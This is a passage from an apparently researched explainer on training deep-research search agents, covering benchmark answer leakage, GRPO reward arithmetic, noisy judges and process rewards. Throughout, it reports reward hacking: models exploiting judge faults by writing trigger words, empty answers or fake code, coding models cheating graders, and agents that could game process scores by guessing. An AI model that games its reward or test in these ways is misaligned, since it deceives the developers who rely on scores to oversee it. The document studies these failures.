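| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 149 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 |

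Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's full score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, so answer leaks can have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap could easily be chance, since the agent got 16 of the 77 questions without metadata leakage right, and 21 of the other 72.

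Leaks probably mattered more on MedMCQA, where the agent found the answers to 507 questions and got about 481 of them right. If it would otherwise have gotten 72.5% of those questions right, which was its score without search, the leaks added about 5 points to its overall score. They added about 1 point if it would have gotten 90.2% right, which was its score on questions without metadata leakage.

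Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's provisional answers just before and just after a leak. On MedMCQA, the share that were correct rose from 19% to 79%. But they counted steps without a provisional answer as wrong, so part of the rise may come from the agent giving an answer for the first time.

An agent can retrieve a leaked answer that it didn't need. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, and scored 99%. It scored 97% on the same questions without search.

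Leaks can also be hard to distinguish from legitimate evidence. Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to draw on curated sources, opened no leaked answers on those 100 questions but had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA. PubMedQA's questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, so some of these "leaks" may be the paper that answers the question, which a careful researcher would want to find.

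Some evaluators respond by changing the questions or the scores. Gritta and colleagues wrote their five new questions because some agents could retrieve full or partial answers to GAIA questions online. Anthropic made small corrections to benchmark scores in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Leaks can distort measures of the search as well as accuracy. If an agent takes its answer from a leaked page, the evidence graph has an edge directly from that search to the answer, which gets the full score for graph shape on a question with parallel constraints. Under a measure based on gold documents, however, the same run looks like a lucky guess because the leaked page has no label. A fixed corpus keeps out leaks from the live web if its builders check the documents, but it cannot remove answers that a model memorised in training.

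## What goes wrong when the outcome label becomes the training reward?

A lucky guess like run B adds one right answer to an evaluation score, but in training it also makes the model more likely to guess again. *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that most search agents still learn from one right-or-wrong reward at the end of each run, which doesn't show how useful each search decision was.

### How a mark changes the model

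Many of these agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needs a second network called a critic to estimate how good a result is. GRPO instead compares several attempts at the same question, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) explains. One training step works like this:

1. The model makes a group of rollouts on one question.
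2. A judge model or a string comparison gives each final answer a reward *r* of 1 or 0.
3. A program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Training makes every token the model wrote more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

In symbols, the advantage of rollout *i* is

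Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The method also limits how much one step can change any token's probability. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) leaves the retrieved text out of the update because the model did not write it.

Suppose a model makes eight rollouts on the Torvay question and three are right. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484, so the advantages are

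right: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29

wrong: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.775

The rollouts might look like this:

| Rollouts | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Took the whole route, like run A | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Guessed from memory, like run B | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | Took the whole route but copied the deputy director's name | 0 | −0.775 |
| 3 | Found the mapmaker but then chose the wrong museum | 0 | −0.775 |

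The guess gets the same advantage as each of the two careful searches. The advantage of a right answer is larger when fewer rollouts are right. If the guess had been the only right answer of the eight, its advantage would have been +2.65.

### One mark for every step

The two agents that copied the wrong name had searched well up to that point, but training penalises all their steps equally. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) states that the reward and the advantage are constant for all steps of a run. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, call it the central bottleneck for deep search agents, whose runs can exceed 20 steps.

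Adding up the advantages shows what the group teaches about each step. Seven of the eight rollouts found the mapmaker, and two of those were right, so the total for that step is

2 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.775 = −1.29

Opening the right staff page has a higher total, 2 × 1.29 − 2 × 0.775 = +1.03, but the guess has the highest, +1.29. Training on this one group therefore discourages the agent from looking for the mapmaker, even though that step is necessary to answer the question properly.

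Other groups can correct this. Roughly, training encourages a step if the rollouts that contain it are right more often than the rest of their group. On questions with thousands of possible answers, guesses are rarely right, so they mostly get negative advantages. On well-known facts, a guess may be right as often as a careful search, and then the reward does not favor searching.

The penalty per token also depends on the rollout's length. Wang and colleagues and *InfoAgent* (2025) use versions of GRPO that divide each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a failed 20,000-token rollout gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a failed 2,000-token one. Some later variants drop this division.

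The accuracy lost by giving every step the same outcome reward is hard to measure directly. As one indication, *EG-GRPO* (2026) added credit for individual steps and raised average accuracy by 4.96 points for a 4B model and 3.64 points for a 30B model.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. If each rollout is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is

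p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.05. The model therefore learns most from questions of moderate difficulty, and a question that helps early in training may stop helping once the model can answer it.

Such groups are common. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three search agents and found that 40.7 to 48.0% of groups had identical outcome rewards. About a quarter of all groups were entirely right and about a seventh entirely wrong. These runs also used a process reward, so the share could be somewhat different under outcome rewards alone.

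Some developers drop the uninformative groups, whose rewards are all the same. Wu and colleagues replace them with copies of groups whose rewards differ. This saves computation but doesn't help the agent with questions it always gets wrong.

A small extra reward can have a large effect in these groups. Wu and colleagues add up to 0.2 for following the required format. Suppose all eight answers are wrong but four have the right format. The rewards are then 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers has the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. The agent may therefore learn mainly about formatting from questions it cannot answer.

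### What answer-only training left behind

Wang and colleagues examined the searches of agents that had learned from outcome rewards alone. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions using a fixed copy of Wikipedia. To earn the reward, an answer had to match a reference exactly. They then tested the agents on seven sets of short factual questions and counted three faults:

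- answering without any search
- sending the same query more than once
- sending an empty, meaningless or malformed query

For the 3B model, 23.36% of runs had at least one fault. Their other figures imply a rate of about 11% for the 7B model. Faulty runs did much worse:

| Model | Runs | Retrieved text contained the answer (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | With a fault | 43.2 | 19.8 |
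| 3B | Without a fault | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| 7B | With a fault | 37.4 | 17.4 |
| 7B | Without a fault | 67.9 | 56.9 |

The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain. With 23.36% of runs faulty, the 3B model's two accuracy figures imply an overall accuracy of 44.5%, but the paper reports 36.0%. The retrieval figures are consistent with the reported total.

The table also doesn't show that the faults caused the wrong answers, because a hard question can make an agent both repeat a query and answer wrongly. Only 33.3% of the 3B model's failures to retrieve the answer, and 19.6% of the 7B model's, involved any of the three faults, so most of these failures had other causes.

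Wang and colleagues then divided the training into two stages. In the first, the reward was 1 if the retrieved text contained a reference answer, regardless of what the agent then answered. In the second, they returned to the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives the results for the 3B model.

| Training | Runs with a fault (%) | Retrieved text contained the answer (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
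| Outcome reward only | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| After stage 1 | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| After stage 2 | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

They conclude that outcome rewards alone don't teach an agent to search well. That fits the first row, but the second stage used only an outcome reward and halved the remaining faults. An outcome reward can evidently improve how an agent searches when it already searches fairly well. The comparison also omits the untrained model's faults, so we can't tell whether answer-only training created these habits or merely failed to remove them.

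Accuracy rose modestly, by an average of 2.7 points for the 3B model and 2.2 for the 7B across the seven test sets. About 60% of the 3B model's gain came from a single test set, Bamboogle. The tasks are also much simpler than BrowseComp's, and the experiments used small models and a search program that returns three passages at a time.

In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that outcome rewards worsen search. They studied agents that zoom in on parts of large photographs, and had a judge model rate the search behind each right answer. On their hardest test, outcome-only training raised a 4B model's accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, but the average search rating fell from 71.5 to 65.6. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its reward without doing the intended task better.

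But those percentages are consistent with the model going from seven right answers to nine on a set of 106 questions. An average over so few runs could easily move by six points by chance. Outcome training in this study raised average accuracy by 2.6 points, but the search-quality rating across all six tests hardly changed, from 82.0 to 82.1.

### Why developers still use outcome rewards

An outcome reward is cheap because the judge only compares two short answers, whereas judging the search means reading tens of thousands of tokens. Wu and colleagues train on about 6,000 questions. With eight rollouts per question, building one of Sang and colleagues' evidence graphs for every rollout would cost about $90,000, at $1.88 per graph.

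An outcome reward is tied to what the user wants, so an agent cannot earn it just by running many searches. The developer also does not have to decide in advance which searches are good.

A reward for searching does not depend on whether the agent's final answer is correct. When Wang and colleagues continued the first training stage, which used such a reward, the agent retrieved the answer more and more often. But after about 50 steps its own answers suddenly got worse, so they had to stop the stage before that point.

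Outcome rewards have also produced large gains. Liu and colleagues compared models that were only told how to use a search tool with models trained with GRPO on answer scores and a format penalty. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions that each require several facts.

| Model | Instructions only (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 56.9 |
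| Qwen3-14B | 35.2 | 60.8 |

Part of the improvement comes from better formatting. The 8B model probably scored below the 4B at first because a strict grader rejected more of its answers for their format. Training also began by having the models imitate example searches, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Even so, the trained 4B model beat the untrained 14B model by 20 points.

### Random marking errors

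If a judge rejects right answers at rate FN and accepts wrong ones at rate FP, a right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference between them is the signal that the model can learn from:

signal = 1 − FN − FP

With a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the training signal has 0.94 of its full strength. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that learning slows as this number falls, stops when it reaches zero and reverses when it is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the signal's size, but not its direction.

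The formula assumes that errors are random, so the judge is equally likely to reject any right answer. Under this assumption, a careful search may go unrewarded on one question, but careful searches still receive more reward than careless ones over many questions.

Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a 7B Qwen model reached 72.0% accuracy when trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of mathematics questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

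### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A systematic error depends on something in the answer or the question. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training models on long sums, where a program can always identify the right answer, and adding errors to the marking. The table shows the percentage of new sums that two of the models got right after training.

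| Fault in the marking | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

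Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay learning without much effect on the final result. That holds for Qwen, but OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the program rejected half of its correct answers. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning can lower the final score.

Systematic rejection did little harm because the models learned to avoid it. In one extreme test, the program rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating English words.

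Systematically accepting answers that contained a trigger word was much worse, and the damage depended on what the model wrote along with that word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still did most of the arithmetic correctly, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and then made up a number. Once nearly every rollout earned a reward, whether right or wrong, the groups no longer provided a useful training signal.

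The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A fault that is rare at first can become common if the model can trigger it at will. When the "python" fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

Judge models have similar faults. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

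These experiments involve arithmetic and other reasoning tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how marking errors affect the training of agents that use tools, so the implications for deep research are partly inference. If a judge sometimes rejects "Dr E. Quillon", the agent would probably learn to write plain names, which is harmless. But if the judge accepts any answer containing the reference answer, the agent could learn to reply "Edda Quillon or Tomas Breck" whenever it has two candidates.

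### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer causes a systematic error even with a perfect judge. Run D shows how this could happen in a search agent's training. Suppose the model makes eight rollouts in September, two months after Tomas Breck became director, but the training data still list Edda Quillon. Five rollouts open the staff page and answer "Tomas Breck". Three guess "Edda Quillon" from memory. The guesses receive +1.29 each and the correct searches −0.775, so training on this question teaches the agent to rely on its memory over the current page.

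The damage from a wrong label depends on whether any rollout gives the same wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model's rollouts can produce from those they cannot. If the reference answer were a misspelt name that no rollout produced, all eight rollouts would score zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) gives this effect as one reason GRPO resists wrong labels.

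Studies of wrong labels may disagree because their wrong labels differ in how often a model would reach them by its own reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results when 60% of the labels were wrong, but not when 90% were. A program produced those wrong labels by randomly changing right answers, and a model would seldom reach such labels by its own reasoning.

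Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the model's own mistakes as wrong labels. They showed that at least 16% of the "wrong" labels in an earlier study were right, which had made training on wrong labels look safer than it was. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong labels scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on right labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

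Unreachable labels can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the reference answers, the model ended up worse than before training. Accidental matches may be part of the reason, because a single match in one of their groups of 16 rollouts has an advantage of +3.87.

Ordinary human errors in the training data also lower accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from a widely used set of database-query tasks and had to correct 372. Training on the original questions gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Deep-research benchmarks seem to have far fewer errors, but developers often train on larger, automatically generated sets of questions, which may get less checking.

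### Keeping only the correct traces

Developers can also use outcome labels to select examples for a model to imitate. They collect many traces, discard those with wrong answers and train the model to reproduce the rest. Wu and colleagues prepared their agent for reinforcement learning this way, using about 4,000 traces that had correct final answers and no obvious tool errors.

The filter keeps run B and discards run C. Lucky guesses rarely pass the filter on questions with thousands of possible answers, but many may pass on questions about well-known facts. Imitation training then teaches the model to copy every step of a lucky run as if it were a good search.

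A few bad examples can affect how a model behaves in later training. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which six coding models imitated a set of traces, only 1.2% of which cheated the grader. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. A lucky guess isn't deliberate cheating, so imitating traces that contain lucky guesses may not have the same effect.

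Imitation learning on filtered traces also discards wrong rollouts, whereas GRPO uses them to make their steps less likely. This may be one reason why, in the results Wang and colleagues compare, a 7B agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 39.6% and one trained on filtered traces averaged 34.8%.

A developer could instead select traces by how the agent searched. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 80,000 traces on two habits: investigating named candidates rather than sending vague queries, and changing direction during the search. A model trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring traces did at least as well on a small set of BrowseComp questions as one trained on all 80,000. It also kept more of its mathematical ability, scoring 43.3% on a competition test, compared with 26.7% for the other model. The paper has no comparison model trained on 10,000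 randomly chosen traces, so the smaller amount of training may explain part of the result, especially in mathematics.

### Reward models and the length of a run

A third use of outcome labels is to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts from a trace whether the trace's answer will be marked right. Developers can then use its predictions to score traces that have no reference answer, or to choose between several runs.

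Such a model learns whatever distinguishes right traces from wrong ones in its training data, and run length is an easy feature to learn. On BrowseComp-Plus, failed runs tended to be much longer than successful ones. Sometimes the reward rule itself links length to failure. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives a reward of zero to any run that exceeds its limit on tokens or tool calls, so the longest runs always count as failures.

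Suppose a developer has 100 labelled traces, and 40 of the 50 short ones and 15 of the 50 long ones are labelled right. A reward model that ignores the content and predicts "right" for every short trace and "wrong" for every long one would be correct on 40 + 35 = 75 of them. If its prediction became the reward, an agent could raise its score by stopping sooner. Run B, with its single search, would score better than run A.

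None of the studies discussed here tests whether a reward model for search traces learns length as a shortcut, so this is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for mathematical reasoning that responded to style: a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained in training when its answers were reworded. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the marking program used a fixed rule, not a learned reward model, and accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. Most models exploited this only partly, though more so when the range was wide or close to the length they would have written anyway.

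The reward model could also learn the opposite shortcut. If agents tended to give up too early on the training questions, long traces would end in correct answers more often, and the reward model might give higher scores to pointless searching.

A researcher could test for either bias by adding redundant searches to a trace, keeping its evidence and answer the same, and checking whether the score changes. Training the reward model on pairs of right and wrong traces that answer the same question and have similar lengths would make length a much less useful clue.

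## Do rewards for the search process do better?

A process reward scores the steps of a run, so it could score run A higher than run B even though both end in the same answer. Researchers first compared outcome and process rewards on mathematics problems, where a person can often check each step on its own.

### Results from mathematics

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school word problems. It measured how often final answers were wrong and how often solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning. Feedback on outcomes alone led to about the same rate of wrong answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. But sound reasoning required feedback on steps, or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback. The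 best results reduced wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and faulty reasoning behind right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found that step labels could improve accuracy too. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder, competition-style problems. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on final answers. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked one per problem. The process model's choice was right 78.2% of the time, the outcome model's 72.4%, and the most common answer 69.6%. The reward models only chose between finished solutions, so the model that wrote them could not learn to exploit the scores.

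Later results are mixed. Having people label each step is expensive, so projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM complete a solution many times from a given step and count how often the answer is right. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that this count measures how likely the later steps are to succeed, not whether the step itself is correct. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on the R1 model lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because the model being trained learns to exploit them during large-scale training.

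Searches are also harder to judge than lines of algebra, which are either valid or not, because the value of a search depends on what the agent already knows. In the six-search Torvay example, the second query was useless only because the first had already found the same page.

### Multiplying the outcome by a process score

In *HaPRL*, Chen and colleagues score the search as a whole instead of each step. Their agents search photographs, not the web. One annotator spent about 28 hours answering 1,104 training questions while a program logged the cursor's movements. The researchers turned each log into a short text that lists the regions the annotator inspected, including dead ends.

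During training, a judge model compares the agent's search with the annotator's. It gives five scores, for whether the search follows the question, finds enough evidence, makes progress, uses the zoom tool properly and reasons only from what is visible. The process score is a weighted average of the five, and

reward = outcome × process

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, train agents that search Wikipedia. Their process score is the share of an agent's searches that a judge model considers useful. The judge sees the reference answer, and it does not count a search that only repeats what earlier ones found. Their formula is

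reward = outcome × (1 + process)

Under both formulas a wrong answer earns nothing, however good the search was. This is known as gating.

The formulas treat lucky guesses differently. Take the earlier group of eight rollouts on the Torvay question, with two careful searches that ended in the right answer, one lucky guess and five wrong answers. Suppose the careful searches have a process score of 0.9 and the guess 0.2. The advantages are then:

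| Rollouts | Outcome only | Outcome × process | Outcome × (1 + process) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 careful searches, right | +1.29 | +1.71 | +1.53 |
| 1 guess, right | +1.29 | −0.13 | +0.69 |
| 5 wrong answers | −0.775 | −0.66 | −0.75 |

The first formula slightly discourages the lucky guess. The second still encourages it, but less than half as strongly as a careful search.

Both formulas also let the model learn from groups in which every answer is right, because the process scores can still differ. However, GRPO magnifies tiny differences in these groups, just as it does with format rewards. If seven right rollouts have a reward of 0.80 and the eighth has 0.82, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer. A gap of 0.02 could easily be an error by the judge.

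### Rewarding each gain in answerability

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, reward a search for making the question easier to answer. Before the first search and after each one, the model answers the question from the information it has so far. Each answer gets a score γ, its word-overlap F₁ against the reference answer. The reward for search *t* is

rₜ = α(γₜ − γₜ₋₁)

where α is normally 0.5. Suppose an agent makes four searches, and the scores are 0.1 at the start and then 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9:

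| Search | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The gains add up to 0.8, the last score minus the first. The scores in between cancel out, so an agent cannot raise its total just by searching more. If one search lowers the score and the next restores it, their rewards cancel.

The process reward does not depend on the final answer, which is rewarded separately. If the agent in the table then copied the wrong name from the staff page, it would still receive 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for its searches.

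However, a search may receive no reward even when later searches depend on it. Search 1 might have identified Ilse Marrend, and the agent could not have found the museum without that information. Word overlap can also reward a search for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, a search found only a person's name, but the score rose from 0.33 to 0.67 because the model's new guess at a date, though still wrong, shared more words with the reference.

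Zhang and colleagues train the model both to search and to give these intermediate answers. They reward correct answers at every stage, which should discourage the model from answering badly at first to make its later gains look larger.

### Rubrics from better and worse runs

In *ARBOR*, Liu and colleagues use a language model to write the criteria for a good search during training. The model receives three rollouts from a group on the same question: the one with the best answer, the one with the worst, and the strongest of the rest. It then describes how the better search differed. For the Torvay question, it might write that a good run identifies the mapmaker before looking for the museum.

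The system tests each draft criterion on the rollouts it came from. It discards the draft if the rollouts' scores on it barely differ, or if rollouts with worse answers tend to score higher. After eight drafts have passed, the language model merges them into criteria that apply to any question, such as stopping only when there is enough evidence.

Two general criteria are active at each training step. A judge model compares pairs of rollouts under each one, and a rollout's rubric score is its average result, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. For a rollout in the correct format, the reward is approximately

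reward = F₁ of the answer + 0.1 × (rubric score − group average)

The actual formula gives below-average rubric scores only a quarter of this weight. The system later drops a criterion if its scores no longer distinguish between rollouts or no longer correlate with better answers.

Because the rubric's weight is small, a fully right answer always earns more than a fully wrong one. But the criteria also apply when all eight answers are wrong, and may then be the only signal. With the rubric scores, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from over 40% to between 23.4% and 32.5%. Groups with identical rewards and only wrong answers fell from about 14% of all groups to about 6%. More rollouts now receive different rewards, but these figures don't measure whether the better searches receive the higher ones.

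### How much does accuracy improve?

The table compares each full method with training on outcomes. For HaPRL, Search-R2 and ARBOR, it shows each model's gain averaged across the test sets. For OASES, it shows the gain on each of three test sets.

| Method | Outcome-trained baseline | Tests | Gain (points) | Search quality measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaPRL | Same models trained with GRPO | Six sets of questions about photographs | 2.5 to 10.3 | Yes, apparently by the training judge |
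| Search-R2 | Search-R1 | Seven sets of short factual questions | 4.6 to 5.4 | Yes, by GPT-5.1 |
| OASES | Same system without process rewards or training on intermediate answers | Three sets of multi-step questions | 1.7 to 2.2 | No |
| ARBOR | Same models trained with GRPO | Four sets of multi-step questions | 2.0 to 4.2 | No |

The process reward accounts for only part of these gains. HaPRL's largest gain, 10.3 points, came from a 4B model that had lost accuracy during an earlier stage of imitation training. When Chen and colleagues used a version of that stage that barely reduced accuracy, the gain was 5.9 points.

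Most of Search-R2's improvement comes from another component, which looks for the first bad step in a rollout and has the agent redo the rollout from there. Adding the process reward to that component raised average accuracy by 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points for the three models tested.

On five test sets, OASES had an average F₁ 4.1 points above the best competing method, which learned from outcomes alone. OASES's gain over its own outcome-trained version is smaller and less certain. The paper lists the full method's score on 2WikiMultihopQA as 58.14 in one table and 59.69 in another. If the lower figure is correct, the full method scored below the version that dropped the process reward but kept the training on intermediate answers (58.64).

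ARBOR's gains are based on grades from a judge model that also scored searches during training. Liu and colleagues therefore had a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, regrade the answers, and the gains were almost unchanged. Exact-match accuracy rose less, by 1.5 to 2.0 points.

In all three papers that tried weaker process signals, some did worse than outcome rewards alone:

- HaPRL's 4B model scored 44.3% with the annotator's searches as a guide. When Chen and colleagues paired each question with the annotator's search for a different question, it scored 28.6%, compared with 34.0% for outcome rewards.
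- In *OASES*, five versions relied on a scorer that had no training on intermediate answers, including one that used GPT-4o. Their average F₁ on the three test sets was 47.5 to 48.1, compared with 48.4 for the version with only outcome rewards.
- In *ARBOR*, criteria that a language model wrote separately for each question, without seeing any rollouts, lowered the 14B model's accuracy by 4.1 points.

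The evidence that the searches themselves improved is weaker. In *HaPRL*, searches that led to correct answers had an average process score of 82.1 after outcome training and 84.8 with the process reward. But the agent was trained to raise this kind of score, so the score would probably increase even if the agent had only learned which features the judge scores highly.

He et al. had GPT-5.1, which played no part in training, compare 700 pairs of traces from Search-R2 and Search-R1. Search-R2's trace had better support for its claims in 19.3% of pairs and worse support in 2.4%, and the rest were ties. It wasted fewer searches in 32.0% of pairs and more in 4.7%. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show what the process reward contributed. It also includes runs with wrong answers, so some of Search-R2's advantage may come from being right more often.

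Process rewards may be most useful early in training. Chen and colleagues trained one model with outcome rewards and another with HaPRL's reward, each on 400 questions, then trained both on another 600 with outcome rewards alone. The additional training raised accuracy by 0.9 points for the model that started with outcome rewards and by 6.1 for the one that started with HaPRL's reward, and two repeats gave similar results. However, five of the six test scores listed for the HaPRL model after the first 400 questions are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a longer training run, so one of the tables may contain an error.

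These tests are all easier than BrowseComp, and HaPRL's agents do not search for documents at all.

### Learning step scores from outcome labels alone

Jia and colleagues try to avoid step labels by training a model to score each step using traces labelled only by whether the final answer is right. They assume that the answer is right if and only if every step was sound.

The model reads a trace and estimates, after each step, the probability *p* that a mistake has occurred by then. A formula combines these into one prediction for the whole trace:

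prediction = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σ e^(pⱼ/α)

The prediction is a weighted average of the model's estimates. Higher probabilities get more weight, and a smaller α increases the difference in weight. If the model estimates 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 after three steps and α = 0.2, the prediction is 0.76, compared with an ordinary average of 0.33. Training compares the prediction with the outcome label and adjusts the estimates.

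Taking the highest probability worked badly because the model learned to judge only the complete trace and gave meaningless scores to the earlier steps. The weighted sum avoids this by giving every step some influence.

For search agents, the weakest-link assumption often fails. The model would learn from run B's right answer that guessing from memory is sound. In run D, it would have to look for a mistake in a faultless search because the reference answer is outdated. Jia and colleagues' proof that the method can find the true step labels also requires that sound partial runs not occur too much more often in failures than in successes. If an agent never answers a certain hard question correctly, its sound steps on that question appear only in failures.

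Jia and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, and it has not been tested on search. Their model found errors and chose between solutions better than other models trained on outcome labels. The error-finding test measures the step scores directly. But the researchers did not use the scores as training rewards, so they have no gain over an outcome reward to compare with the gains from other methods.

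### Can an agent game a gated reward?

The main objection to process rewards is that an agent may learn to score well without searching well. He and colleagues reply that gating prevents this. Gating does stop an agent from earning rewards by retrieving useful pages and then answering wrongly. An ungated retrieval reward, such as the one in the two-stage training described earlier, allows this. But He and colleagues don't compare their reward with an ungated version, so their results don't show how much difference the gate makes.

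An agent can still exploit the scorer when its answer is right. Search-R2's process score is the share of searches that were useful, so an agent can raise it by searching less. In the Torvay example, three of the six searches found something new, so with a right answer that run would get a reward of 1 + 3/6 = 1.5. An agent that finds the mapmaker with one search and then guesses the director from memory would get 1 + 1/1 = 2 if the guess is right.

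If careful six-search runs are right 90% of the time, their average reward is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The shortcut's average reward is higher whenever the guess is right more than 67.5% of the time. With a plain outcome reward, the guess would have to be right more than 90% of the time, so this process reward can make guessing more attractive.

Gating also offers little protection if the scorer is misleading. The HaPRL model trained with mismatched human searches had the same gate as the others, yet it scored more than 5 points below the outcome-trained model.

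The process score matters more as the agent improves. When an agent is right 90% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight rollouts contain only right answers. In those groups, the process score alone determines which rollouts training reinforces.

*ARBOR* guards against gaming by dropping a criterion when its scores no longer go with better answers. But it does so only if the correlation, calculated over the criterion's whole period of use, falls below zero. A criterion that had worked well for a long time could therefore stay in use for some time after agents began to exploit it.

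Researchers could test for gaming directly by having people or an independent judge rate searches throughout training. If the training scores kept rising while the independent ratings stalled or fell, the agent would be learning to game the scorer. None of the four studies of search agents reports such a test. Their accuracy gains suggest that the agents learned more than how to game a scorer, but the training was short (60 steps for ARBOR and 300 for Search-R2), and gaming might appear only later.

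### What gating leaves unsolved

A gate is only as reliable as the outcome label. In the earlier September example, five careful searches lead to "Tomas Breck", while three guesses match the outdated reference answer, "Edda Quillon". HaPRL's process judge scores only runs already marked right, so it would not score the five careful searches. Suppose it gives each guess a process score of 0.2. The rewards are then 0.2 for each guess and 0 for each careful search, and the advantages are +1.29 and −0.775, the same as with outcome rewards alone.

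Without a gate, a wrong label can still penalize a useful search. Under OASES, the model might answer "Edda Quillon" from memory before it opens the staff page and score 1, then answer "Tomas Breck" afterwards and score 0. The search that found the correct answer would get a reward of −0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliable outcome marks.

Gating also gives no credit for a good search that ends in a wrong answer. The two rollouts that reached the right staff page but copied the wrong name get the same penalty as the other failures. When all eight rollouts fail, as often happens on the hardest questions, every gated reward is zero and the model learns nothing.

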